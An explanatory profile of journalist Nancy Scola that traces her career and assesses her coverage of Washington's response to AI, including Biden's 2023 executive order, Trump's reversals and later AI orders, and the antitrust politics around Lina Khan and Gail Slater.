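# Nancy Scola's reporting on Washington's political response to AI

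## Who is Nancy Scola, and how did she come to cover technology and government?

Nancy Scola is an American journalist in Washington, D.C., who writes about technology and politics. She worked on technology policy in Congress before becoming a journalist, and later reported on it for the Washington Post and the political news company Politico. She is now a contributing writer at Politico Magazine, Politico's long-form arm. Her work bears on the politics of AI because she covered Washington's arguments over internet service, phone mergers and ride-hailing apps long before chatbots arrived, though she is not mainly an AI reporter. More recently she has commented on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and profiled Gail Slater, the lawyer President Trump chose to run the Justice Department's antitrust (anti-monopoly) division.

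### Congress, a campaign and techPresident

Scola studied anthropology at George Washington University and then at Boston University. Her Washington career began at Social Compact, a nonprofit that mapped city neighborhoods to show businesses where they might invest. In 2001, according to HuffPost's *Nancy Scola*, an author biography, she joined the staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, where she worked under Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. The committee investigates how federal agencies do their jobs. Scola spent five years there and, according to Personal Democracy Forum's *Nancy Scola*, worked on technology policy and online communications.

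She then worked for Mark Warner, now a senator from Virginia, who was thinking about running for president in 2008. Scola handled his technology and innovation policy and his relations with people in the technology world. The campaign never happened. Scola (2009) later told readers that she had helped someone figure out "whether or not he wanted to be president," and that he didn't.

Scola's political jobs were all on the Democratic or liberal side. She worked for Waxman and Warner, both Democrats, was briefly chief online editor at Air America, the liberal talk-radio company, and blogged for the political site MyDD. This background doesn't make her later reporting wrong, but it is relevant when weighing her coverage of either party.

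Scola became a full-time writer through her job at techPresident. The site belonged to Personal Democracy Forum, an annual conference and daily blog about how technology was changing politics, which the writer Micah Sifry had founded with Andrew Rasiej. In Nieman Reports' *Cameras, Action and Accountability*, Sifry recalled an email they received in December 2006, which said that students supporting Barack Obama had opened a website with 24,000 members. He and Rasiej concluded that the internet would matter far more in the 2008 election than it had in 2004, and they launched techPresident in February 2007. MediaPost's *Personal Democracy Forum Launches TechPresident.com* (2007) reported that the contributors included Zephyr Teachout, who had been internet director for Howard Dean's 2004 campaign.

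Much of TechPresident's early work was tracking how many "friends" each candidate had on MySpace and Facebook, how often blogs mentioned them, and what videos voters were making about them. The nonpartisan site won a $10,000 grand prize for innovation in journalism, according to J-Lab's *TechPresident.com Wins $10,000 Knight-Batten Innovations Award*. Scola became associate editor in 2008. She edited the daily newsletter, broke news, interviewed people who worked in the field and wrote running analysis. During the 2008 election, she helped lead Twitter Vote Report, in which independent programmers, election-protection groups and news organizations such as NPR pooled reports on how the voting was going.

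### Magazines, the Post and Politico

While at techPresident, Scola also wrote for The American Prospect, a liberal magazine of politics and policy. She introduced herself there as a guest blogger in October 2009 and said she hoped to be a guide to where the "geekiest" topics, such as telecom policy and food safety, meet the broader culture. Her posts from that week, archived on The American Prospect's *Nancy Scola* page, are mostly about broadband and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. She was rude about the Republican senators who opposed net neutrality rules. She also passed on a warning from Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that the rules regulators had just proposed would leave them enormous discretion.

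Scola sometimes wrote as an outright advocate, as she did in 2011 when AT&T was seeking approval to buy T-Mobile for $39 billion. Her article "The Return of Big Bell", in The American Prospect, opposed the deal, which would have combined the country's second- and fourth-largest mobile carriers. AT&T had told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, that the merger would make the market more competitive because both networks were short of capacity and could do more together. Scola traced this way of talking about competition to Robert Bork, the law professor whose book had convinced most courts by the late 1970s that antitrust law exists only to protect consumers. By that standard, a market can lose a competitor and still count as competitive if consumers end up better off.

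She replied by citing Richard Posner, a federal judge from the same conservative school. Ronald Reagan had appointed him, and he had once been a lawyer for AT&T. Posner had written that the 1980s breakup of the old AT&T telephone monopoly was arguably the most successful remedy of its kind in antitrust history. He was a shrewd choice, since AT&T could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of business. But Scola admitted that splitting up a landline monopoly is not the same as stopping two mobile carriers from merging. The history does show that one can believe in markets and still think some companies are too big, which was worth saying in a Washington that had learned its antitrust from Bork. Scola also worried that higher prices would fall on Black cell phone owners, 41 percent of whom used their phones to get online, compared with 29 percent of white owners. Black users were also less likely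 to have broadband at home.

Scola also became a technology and politics correspondent for the Atlantic, where she wrote about the people trying to define what an open internet was for. Nextgov's *Author Archive* lists some of these pieces, including one on the conservative case for an open internet that Darrell Issa, a House Republican, was making, and another on a "declaration of Internet freedom" whose drafters had not said whose interests it represented. She wrote a column for Next City, a publication about urban affairs, which also published her long feature on Uber in November 2013.

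The Uber piece opens with a ride to the San Francisco airport before five in the morning. Scola (2013) gives the figures the company emailed her afterward (19 minutes and 43 seconds, 14.35 miles, $54.04) and admits that she was charmed. The trip made her notice how much she had always disliked taking cabs, and wonder what other broken systems she was putting up with. She then explains that Americans had been hiring cars with drivers for more than a century, and that the rules that had built up in that time had not been written with an app in mind. She thought the best place to watch whether Uber would remake the market or be remade by it was Washington, where regulation is "both business and sport." Enthusiasm for leaving Uber unregulated was common in writing about the company at the time, and setting the story among regulators was a less obvious choice.

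The Washington Post hired her the next year. *WaPo hires new tech reporter* (Roush, 2014) reprints the staff memo in which two of the paper's financial editors announced that she would start on June 30 in a lead role on The Switch, the Post's technology policy blog. They praised the Uber feature and her "high-altitude view" of technology's effect on society, which they attributed to her background in anthropology. But they wanted her to contribute old-fashioned reporting and breaking news to the blog, which was still establishing its niche among many competitors.

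Scola moved from the Post to Politico as a technology reporter shortly after a trip to Havana, according to Next City's *Stories by Nancy Scola*. She became a senior technology reporter, and ITIF's *Nancy Scola* places her at Politico Pro, the company's subscription service for policy professionals. Those readers already know what a bill is and pay to learn who is advancing or blocking it, so the work is very different from explaining telecom law to the general public. Scola also wrote often for Politico Magazine, where she had more room to explain. Roush (2021) reported in *Politico senior tech reporter Scola to depart* that she would leave the newsroom near the end of February 2021 but keep her connection with the magazine.

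She has since worked more independently. Her features have appeared in New York, Wired, The Information, Washingtonian and the Atlantic, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Nancy Scola*, and she teaches journalism and strategic communications at Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business. She previously taught digital journalism to master's students at Georgetown.

She also publishes Slow Build, an email newsletter on technology and society that she started around the time she left Politico. In *The Interviews*, a series of eight conversations from May to October 2021, Scola talked to both people who had worked inside the technology industry and people who criticized it. Judd Legum explained how his newsletter, Popular Information, tried to hold Facebook to account. Matt Perault, who had left Facebook, said it would have felt inauthentic to wake up the next morning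 and call it a terrible company. Jen Pahlka, explaining why government still struggles with digital services, said, "It's not really technology." Sifry, whose site had set out in 2007 to chronicle what the internet would do for politics, described online politics as a lost opportunity and told her, "We didn't anticipate how much capital could adapt."

### How she works

As she was launching Slow Build, Scola told TheBridge, a networking group for people in technology, policy and politics, what she had learned from her earlier job on the committee. She said that problems that look easy generally get a lot tougher once it is your job to solve them. When a source insists that the answer to a perplexing problem is obvious, she takes that as a reason to "keep digging."

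This seems like good advice, but a reporter who used to work alongside officials may be too ready to agree when they call a problem complicated. Officials like to say this, sometimes because they would rather not deal with the problem. Scola's other answers suggest that she still holds them accountable.

TheBridge also asked her what innovators and policymakers could learn from each other, and she criticized both. She said policymakers have learned to think first about who a policy will affect and how, if only because journalists will holler at them when they don't. People who build technology tend to leave that question until the end. It bothered her that many of them seemed to accept intellectually that this was no longer best practice but kept building the same way. Her complaint about policymakers was that they don't try things, rather than the usual one that they don't understand technology.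 She said they have too little faith in human ingenuity, including their own, and very few are inclined to experiment. She gave the example of Congress, saying that when people discuss how to redesign it to reduce partisanship, they usually suggest only that Republicans and Democrats sit in alternate seats at the State of the Union.

Scola was already working in roughly this way in the summer of 2009, when she wrote a round-up of what people were doing online in response to the protests in Tehran. Federal News Network (2009) quoted her as writing that making sense of it all was "a real challenge." Then it came out that Jared Cohen, a State Department staffer in his twenties, had asked Twitter to postpone a planned service interruption so that Iranians could keep using it. Cohen's admirers nearly credited him with saving the country.

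For "The Next Diplomatic Cable", published that July in The American Prospect, Scola asked the State Department how Cohen had reached Twitter, but officials wouldn't tell her. She decided that a single contact was mostly symbolic, and wrote about the program it belonged to, which Hillary Clinton's advisers had named "21st-century statecraft." The program combined publicity, such as YouTube channels and a map of Clinton's travels, with more practical projects. Officials hoped to send text-message reminders to HIV patients in South Africa, and a plan to let Americans donate to Pakistani refugees by text had gone from idea to official program in under a week. Alec Ross, Clinton's adviser for innovation, told Scola that the diplomacy got the attention but that he cared most about development work.

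She also found a legal obstacle in the Smith-Mundt Act, which barred the government from distributing in the United States the propaganda it made for foreigners. So when Obama spoke in Cairo, anyone in the world except Americans could sign up for the State Department's text updates. The law was supposed to slow the department down in this way, but Scola suggested that the internet had made it obsolete, since anyone could run the government's Farsi tweets through Google's translator.

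Near the end of the article, she raises objections to the program. Iranians might use Facebook to support leaders who wanted nuclear weapons, and mobile banking might send money to the Taliban. A government can shut off internet providers far more easily than it could have stopped every horse in Paul Revere's Boston, and it may be unwise to build diplomacy on networks that private companies own. These are good questions, and the article would be better if she had put them to someone. She quotes no outside critic and ends with an unnamed State Department insider, who told her there wasn't much choice because the whole world was getting connected. By the standard she later described to TheBridge, she should have kept digging after that answer.

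## What has she reported and said about federal AI policy?

Scola's traceable work on federal AI policy consists of a magazine list from September 2023 and a short comment she posted on the social network Bluesky in January 2025. No AI policy article under her byline has turned up from the Obama years or Trump's first term, though she spent part of that time writing for Politico Pro's subscribers and may have covered the subject there. None of the interviews she published in her newsletter in 2021 is about AI policy. In May 2026 she wrote for The Information about Michael Selig, who heads the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and was trying to stop states from eliminating prediction markets, where people bet on real events. The article was about betting rather than AI, though Washington was having a similar fight over state AI laws.

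### The Washingtonian list

Scola (2023) wrote well over a hundred short entries on the people she thought mattered most in Washington-area technology for *DC's 2023 Tech Titans*, a list that the city magazine Washingtonian published nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She opened with AI, which she called a bright spot in a year of layoffs and bank failure. She also traced Washington's connection with AI to the early 1960s, when researchers in the field got their first meaningful funding from the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA. By 2023, DARPA was running a program called AI Forward to work out how AI could best serve national defense.

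The Tech Titans list is much thinner reporting than her Uber feature. Most of the quotations come from blog posts, press releases and conference talks, and nothing in the AI entries suggests that she interviewed anyone. A magazine is also unlikely to be hard on someone it names a Tech Titan. The list does show whom an experienced Washington reporter thought worth watching just before the federal government took its first major action on AI.

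Her best pick was probably Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. In January 2023, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing potential harms from AI systems. Scola wrote that the framework had helped put a "low-profile organization" at the center of Washington's arguments about AI. Later events supported her view. Members of both parties proposed a bill to make federal agencies use the framework, FedScoop reported, and President Biden soon gave NIST much more to do.

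She also picked Rohit Chopra, who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chopra had written that April that civil rights law has no exemption for new technologies, referring to the algorithms lenders use to decide who gets credit. This is a clever position for a regulator because it requires no new AI law. Lending discrimination is illegal whether a loan officer or a program does it. But the position depends on who runs the agency, and Trump fired Chopra in February 2025.

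From outside government, Scola chose Alondra Nelson, who had left the White House science office that February and was still influential in debates over AI's effects on society. She also chose Victoria Espinel, whose software trade group had worked on AI for years before the rest of Washington caught "AI fever," and Aalok Mehta, who handled US policy for OpenAI. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people lobbying on AI that year.

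The list has some odd gaps. Scola included Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House science office, but her entry doesn't mention AI. The section on officials is meant to cover "electeds" but includes no member of Congress. Congress is represented mainly by Travis Moore, whose group TechCongress had placed another two dozen technologists there as fellows that year. Scola did note that the post of US chief technology officer had been empty since Biden took office, which made the deputy, Deirdre Mulligan, unusually important. This was useful to know because the White House was about to issue instructions on AI to the whole government.

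### What Biden ordered and how Trump undid it

Biden signed the 111-page AI executive order on October 30, 2023, less than eight weeks after the list appeared. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of Biden's approach, says the Brookings Institution called the order the longest executive order ever written.

Its toughest provision concerned the most powerful models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to release the model. Biden also told NIST to write guidelines for the testing and the Commerce Department to work on ways of labeling AI-made material.

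Much of the rest was about how the government itself used AI. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, and the White House budget office drafted guidance on what those officers would do. Agencies also had smaller jobs. For example, FedScoop reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had to run a health care competition called a "tech sprint."

Biden had issued the order without a vote in Congress, and Trump revoked it the same way on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Revoking an order doesn't automatically erase the guidance agencies have already written under it. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement. *Trump’s new Executive Order on AI* (2025) reported that it gave officials 180 days to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." According to FedScoop, it also directed them to revise or rescind work that had grown out of Biden's order.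 The plan came out that July. It drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

In a January 21 post, the day after the revocation, Scola predicted without giving a reason that the issuing of Biden's order would come to look like a "surprisingly significant moment in the political timeline."

She was talking about the signing of the order and about politics, so she could be right even if the order never made any AI model safer. She gave no date by which anyone could check her claim. The arguments for and against it that follow are not hers.

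### Did the order change politics?

The Republican platform of July 2024 is the easiest evidence to find in her favor. In it, the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order," which it said hindered AI innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The order was then less than nine months old. Most executive orders about technology are never mentioned in a party platform, but repealing this one became a campaign promise, which Trump kept on his first day back in office.

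It's harder to show that the order turned technology investors against Biden. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz backed Trump in July 2024 and gave Biden's AI policy as one of their reasons. But they also complained about his treatment of cryptocurrency and his proposal to tax gains on investments that people hadn't yet sold. Those two issues affected their finances more directly, and we can't tell how much the AI order mattered to them.

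Trump's position changed a good deal that year. In February 2024, according to Third Way's *Who Has JD Vance’s Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024), he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there." He then chose Vance, who strongly believed in leaving AI alone, as his running mate, and by October the two had met with and raised money from prominent people in the industry. Biden's order may have helped by giving those people something to oppose. Or perhaps Trump wanted donors and would have found them anyway.

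When Biden signed the order, Politico reported, in a passage that Political Wire quotes, that it drew immediate support from both the tech industry and its critics. That also doesn't fit the story of a revolt very well. Politico added that the order's size suggested a White House trying to "paper over" a growing conflict between rival AI factions, some of them powerful among Democrats. So the order didn't turn the technology industry as a whole against Biden. More plausibly, it gave a group of investors one more reason to leave and gave Republicans a specific document to attack. That makes the signing a real political event, but calling it "surprisingly significant" still overstates its importance if this is all the evidence.

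Scola predicted only that the order would look significant, and Pirate Wires, an unfriendly source, offers some support for that. It argues that the first Trump administration started national AI policy, but that Biden's will probably be "forever credited" with the foundational work because ChatGPT came out while he was president. If that's right, people will remember the order partly because of good timing, which would still fit Scola's prediction.

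### Which of its ideas came back?

Better support for her prediction came in June 2026, when Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Biden's officials had also wanted to know what the strongest models could do, but they had demanded test results rather than access to the models themselves.

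On paper, neither president required licensing. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* gives the reactions of two analysts at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Wayne Crews was pleased that Trump had rejected formal licensing but disliked the hints that government would decide which models count as "frontier" and which companies are "trusted partners." Jessica Melugin thought the order left plenty of room for later overreach. They had reason to worry, because that same month, Lawfare reports, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Biden's order contained nothing that strong.

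The new framework is also less open than Biden's order. Biden published all 111 pages of his order, but in early November 2026 the Trump administration was refusing to release information about how its framework works, The Information reported. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticized the secrecy.

On September 29, 2026, companies signed with Trump the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The closer precedent is a set of voluntary promises that Biden got from AI companies in July 2023, three months before his order.

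The idea that government should know what is inside the most powerful models before the public gets them returned under a president who had campaigned against Biden's order, which contained it, but the order's civil rights provisions did not. Biden's order doesn't deserve all the credit for this. The June order was largely about security, and a government that feared AI-assisted hacking might well have asked for early access without Biden's order. Still, Biden's order came first, which is a fairly good reason for a historian to mention it.

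### A short life and no law

The order lasted less than fifteen months. Scola's prediction was about politics, and the order's short life counts much less against that because repeal sometimes makes a policy famous. It would nearly refute a prediction that the order would be important policy, since agencies had little time to carry it out before Trump told them to review that work.

The absence of a statute is more serious, because an order that had led to one would clearly belong in the timeline. Five weeks after the signing, a House subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2023). Scola had once worked for the parent committee, when it had a different name. Congress did not turn the order into law after the hearing.

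Trump has had the same trouble with Congress. In 2025 his administration tried twice to get a federal law overriding state AI laws, and failed both times. Senators removed such a provision from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and Congress later kept similar language out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflicted with Trump's policy, and to set conditions under which states with such laws could lose their share of the remaining federal money for expanding internet access.

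The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which arrived in March 2026. The Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) described it as a broad framework under which Congress would "preempt state AI laws" that the White House considered too burdensome. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that a federal law had new momentum but no roadmap for passage, and that Republicans disagreed about how AI was affecting voters and children.

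The best evidence against Scola's prediction is the fight over state AI laws. By the end of 2025 the main argument about AI in Washington was whether states could regulate it, and the most bitter part of that argument was among Republicans. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that David Sacks, the White House AI czar, had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president. The quarrel arose because state legislatures passed laws that companies wanted gone, and Biden's order isn't needed to explain any of it.

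The week Trump signed the December order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was rewriting a bill that would have required developers of powerful models to report incidents and prepare safety plans. Axios's sources said her version matched, almost word for word, a safety law that California had passed that year. Biden's order had also tried to make developers of the strongest models tell the government about their risks. State lawmakers may have reached the idea on their own, but after January 2025 they were the ones trying to make it law. Trump had told his attorney general to look for state AI laws to challenge.

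## How does she explain which technology ideas win in Washington?

Biden's AI order was one case of an idea that fell out of favor in Washington and then partly came back. In 2025 Scola twice discussed why some ideas catch on in Washington and others don't on The Realignment, a podcast about American politics. The first conversation used antitrust rather than AI as its case study, and she has also reported on what happened to antitrust under Trump.

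### Two conversations about ideas

In The Realignment's July 10, 2025 episode, *How to Win the New Ideas War in Washington*, Scola and host Marshall Kosloff discussed what decides which new ideas win, how mainstream and alternative media shape policy, and which ideas were rising six months into Trump's second term. Their case study was Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, and the revival of the antitrust movement. The episode notes also advertised a job in the Abundance and Growth program at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Even a brilliant paper's ideas usually need funding for the people who work on them.

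She returned on September 18 for The Realignment's *The Anti-Monopoly Summit, Abundance 2025, & National Conservatism*, about three conferences in Washington that month. She and Kosloff discussed how far the conferences contradicted one another, why bipartisan events are hard to hold amid such polarization, and how politicians can use ideas to build a personal brand when voters distrust the establishment.

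The National Conservatism Conference is a meeting of the "new right," which wants government to defend the nation and its traditions and has less faith in free markets than Reagan's Republicans had. Niskanen Center's *The intellectual support for Trumpism* names National Conservatism as one of the places where political theorists embraced Trump. Abundance 2025 was for people who think America has too little housing, energy and infrastructure, largely because its own rules make building slow. The Anti-Monopoly Summit was a meeting of Khan's movement. Two of that movement's leaders, Matt Stoller and Zephyr Teachout, argued in The Nation's *Monopoly v. Democracy* (2026) that economic concentration is depriving Americans of their freedom. Teachout was among techPresident's first contributors.

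These ideas do conflict. An abundance supporter and an anti-monopolist may both want cheaper housing, but the first blames the rules and the second is more likely to ask who profits from the shortage. The two camps also disagree about organized labor. The Realignment (2025) recommended an article by the journalist Josh Barro arguing that abundance will require fighting labor unions in Democratic cities, while Khan's movement has tried to make antitrust law do more for workers.

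The podcast also covered a poll in which Democratic voters preferred "populism" to "abundance." Answers to such questions depend a good deal on the wording, and even a popular idea needs people in Washington who can carry it out. The podcast is also not neutral in this dispute. By September it was based at the Niskanen Center, a think tank where Steve Teles, a frequent guest and a leading advocate of abundance, is a senior fellow.

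### How Lina Khan's idea reached power

Khan began by attacking Robert Bork's consumer standard, which Scola had complained about in 2011. Under it, a company that keeps prices low has little to fear from antitrust law. Khan's paper "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" was about such a company. She accepted that Amazon could offer low prices, according to The Williams Record, her old college's student newspaper. But she argued that its growing market power threatened consumers and society in ways that prices don't show.

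The paper helped a group of scholars called the New Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who opposed monopolies. The Nation (2023) reported that their arguments had moved from law journals and left-wing publications into the federal government within a few years. In 2021 Biden made Khan, then 32, chair of the FTC. Stacy Mitchell, who helps run an advocacy group in the movement, told the magazine that the reformers would have picked Khan themselves.

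In *The Antitrust Stack*, Long (2025) used language models and other computational methods to trace Khan's influence through several layers, in this order: scholarship and public statements, "soft law" such as guidelines explaining how an agency reads a statute, the cases the agency brings, and binding court decisions. Long found that Khan had widened antitrust's concerns beyond consumers to other groups, especially workers, and had made the debate more of a moral one.

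An idea can get through most of these layers without a new law. A scholar publishes it, a president appoints her, and her agency issues guidelines and files cases. This is quick, but the next president can appoint someone who disagrees, which is the same weakness Biden's AI executive order had. Judges are also harder to persuade than presidents. In 2023 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to stop Microsoft from buying the game maker Activision Blizzard, saying the FTC hadn't proved that the deal would hurt competition.

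Khan had plenty of critics by then. Fortune (2024) reported that Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale professor, called her a "competition cop," and that the CNBC host Jim Cramer said she would be a "one-woman wrecking crew for your portfolio." Cramer's complaint is a weak argument against antitrust, since monopolies are often very good for their shareholders. Corley's ruling is a more serious problem for Khan, because it suggests that her movement had won over the White House before working out how to prove its case in court.

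Khan answered her critics on *Capitalisn't*, a podcast from the University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth. She argued that conflicts of interest among corporate lawyers, consultants, academics and former officials distort policy and court rulings. She may be right, but that is a convenient belief after losing in court, and it doesn't establish whether the Activision case was sound. A better reply is that the new Trump administration was continuing many of her policies, including her merger guidelines and major lawsuits. That was a success for her, though how much of one depended on whether her opponents would keep those policies.

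### Gail Slater and the right's quarrel with Big Tech

Slater would have to keep them going at the Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC. Scola first wrote about her in December 2024, in "Trump Chooses a 'Happy Warrior' as His Antitrust Cop," an article with Nick Wingfield for The Information. It begins about a decade earlier, when Slater was general counsel of the Internet Association, a technology trade group, and was working on net neutrality legislation with Gigi Sohn, who ran an internet rights nonprofit. Although Slater represented the industry, she got on well with some of its critics.

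Scola also witnessed what may have been the high point of the alliance between left and right. On April 2, 2025, the startup investor Y Combinator held a "Little Tech" summit in Washington, where Khan and Steve Bannon spoke. Semafor cites Scola's account of the two posing for a photograph. "My girl!" Bannon said, and told Khan, "We want you back." Khan replied that everyone was relying on Bannon to keep up the fight for the populists. The same day, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025), Slater criticized large technology companies for citing national security as a reason not to enforce competition law in AI.

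Scola's profile of Slater appeared in Politico Magazine that May. It raised the question of whether the right's anger at Big Tech, which was mostly about companies removing posts and banning users, could turn into serious antitrust enforcement. Raw Story's *'Next great hope'* quotes several of the people in it. Luther Lowe, who had spent years trying to get governments to act against Google when he worked at Yelp, said he was a Democrat but "could not be happier" about Slater. Bannon said that left and right were in "an uneasy coalition" and that Slater was key to it. (Raw Story gives the second remark to Khan, but Scola's own post about the article gives it to Bannon.)

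At her confirmation hearing in February, Slater had connected the two complaints by arguing that when only a few big platforms exist, "someone can be disappeared from the Internet quite easily." If there were many platforms, losing an account on one would matter much less. Her deputy, Roger Alford, told Politico that censorship was "the downstream manifestation of monopoly power." He also dismissed the worry that the administration would use antitrust to punish its enemies, saying that companies had made the same accusation under both parties and lost each time they took it to court.

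The argument is reasonable, but it was a risky basis for a coalition. It gave Republicans a reason to break up the platforms only while they were angry about censorship, and a company can address that complaint by leaving conservatives' posts up, without getting smaller.

In May 2025 the coalition still looked fairly healthy. Axios (2025) reported that the Justice Department was pressing ahead with two cases against Google and arguing that the company was using investments in generative AI to protect its dominance. Jim Jordan, a House Republican, had just tried to weaken the FTC's antitrust powers through a budget bill, but he gave up after the White House and the FTC's Republican chair objected.

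By November the bipartisan alliance against Big Tech was falling apart. A court had declined to break up Google over its search monopoly, and the Justice Department had approved Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) blamed Trump's embrace of AI and his friendlier relations with the companies, which had paid millions to settle his complaints about content and donated to his White House ballroom. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative populist think tank, said the uncharitable explanation was that executives had cozied up to the White House and were now directing it behind the scenes. The charitable one was that AI is so new and disruptive that the government has to pause and rethink how it regulates technology. An FTC spokesman said the agency was proud to support Trump's technology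 agenda and still held lawbreakers accountable "no matter how big or small."

Bannon and Khan's friendship had also become awkward. Khan was helping to run the transition of Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor-elect, and Bannon was calling for an investigation into whether Mamdani, a US citizen, was in the country legally.

Slater resigned on February 12, 2026, after less than a year in the job. Axios' *DOJ's antitrust shakeup could spark dealmaking* (2026) reported that she seems to have quit to avoid being fired. Her trouble apparently began when she opposed a settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment. The department had sued to block the deal. Her head of merger enforcement and Alford lost their jobs afterward. ABA Journal's *Justice Department's head of antitrust resigns amid tensions on enforcement* also described her departure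 as an ouster, after a conflict with department leaders over how aggressively to enforce the law.

Semafor's explanation is that Trump's interest in antitrust was "always, and only," about speech online. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, Trump gained leverage over TikTok, and Meta and YouTube stopped trying to control political speech, the White House had what it wanted. This is probably right about Trump, since it fits the timing and explains why he dropped the cause though none of the companies had gotten smaller. It is less convincing about everyone else. Slater lost her job in a dispute that began with a merger of networking companies, which had nothing to do with censorship, and Semafor notes that the department was still seeking stiffer remedies against Google over its advertising business.

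The antitrust division's leadership has been confusing since then. Omeed Assefi took over temporarily. In June, *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Trump was expected to nominate Adam Candeub, the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission. That summer Stanley Woodward, the department's associate attorney general, took direct charge of the division without an announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Several Democrats questioned Candeub's independence at his confirmation hearing, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*.

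Woodward has since defended political control of antitrust. In Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*, he called it "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. He has a point that somebody accountable to voters should be in charge, but Slater was also a political appointee, confirmed by the Senate 78 to 19. Khan and Slater both got the kind of job that lets a person turn an idea into policy, and Slater's case shows how little power the job carries once the president loses interest. Lowe, who had been happy about her appointment, was by then encouraging people to help the European Commission enforce its own competition rules against Apple and Google.

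### Did Democrats swing too hard?

In January 2025, the month that the heads of Google, Meta and Amazon stood near Trump at his inauguration, Scola asked whether Democrats had been too aggressive toward Big Tech. Democrats are still arguing about this. In an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, one consultant said the party needs powerful business leaders on its side to win the White House in 2028, and pointed to what happened with Musk in 2024. The consultant also warned that most large companies had largely stayed within the law when they paid for Trump's favorite causes, and that their lawyers would entangle Democrats in legal fights.

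That may be good electoral advice, but it doesn't show that the swing drove the companies to Trump. When their chiefs went to the inauguration, Trump had already chosen Slater and promised to go after Big Tech, so they can't have been sure of gentler treatment. Companies that want something from the government tend to court whoever runs it. If that happened here, Google's chief executive might have attended even if Democrats had been much nicer to the company.

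### Government efficiency and lobbying

That January, Scola also pointed to the first Trump administration's attempt to reinvent government as a precedent for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that Musk led. She had written about that period in her June 2023 profile of Jennifer Pahlka for The Information. The profile opens in the spring of 2017 with Pahlka, then on a Pentagon advisory board, watching a young military analyst use clunky, outdated software to try to make out a suspicious car in aerial footage.

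The comparison is useful because it shows that Musk was not the first outsider to arrive under Trump with plans to make government work more like a business. It is weaker on methods, because Musk's team quickly cut staff and canceled contracts on a large scale, which is a very different reform from replacing software.

Scola does not appear to have published any reporting on how AI companies lobby over AI rules. The closest she has come is moderating a debate on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products over competitors'. The debate aired in August 2026 on *Creative Discussion*, a podcast from the technology policy think tank ITIF. Joseph Coniglio of ITIF opposed the bill and Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute supported it. Members of Congress first proposed the bill in 2021, the year Khan took over the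 FTC.
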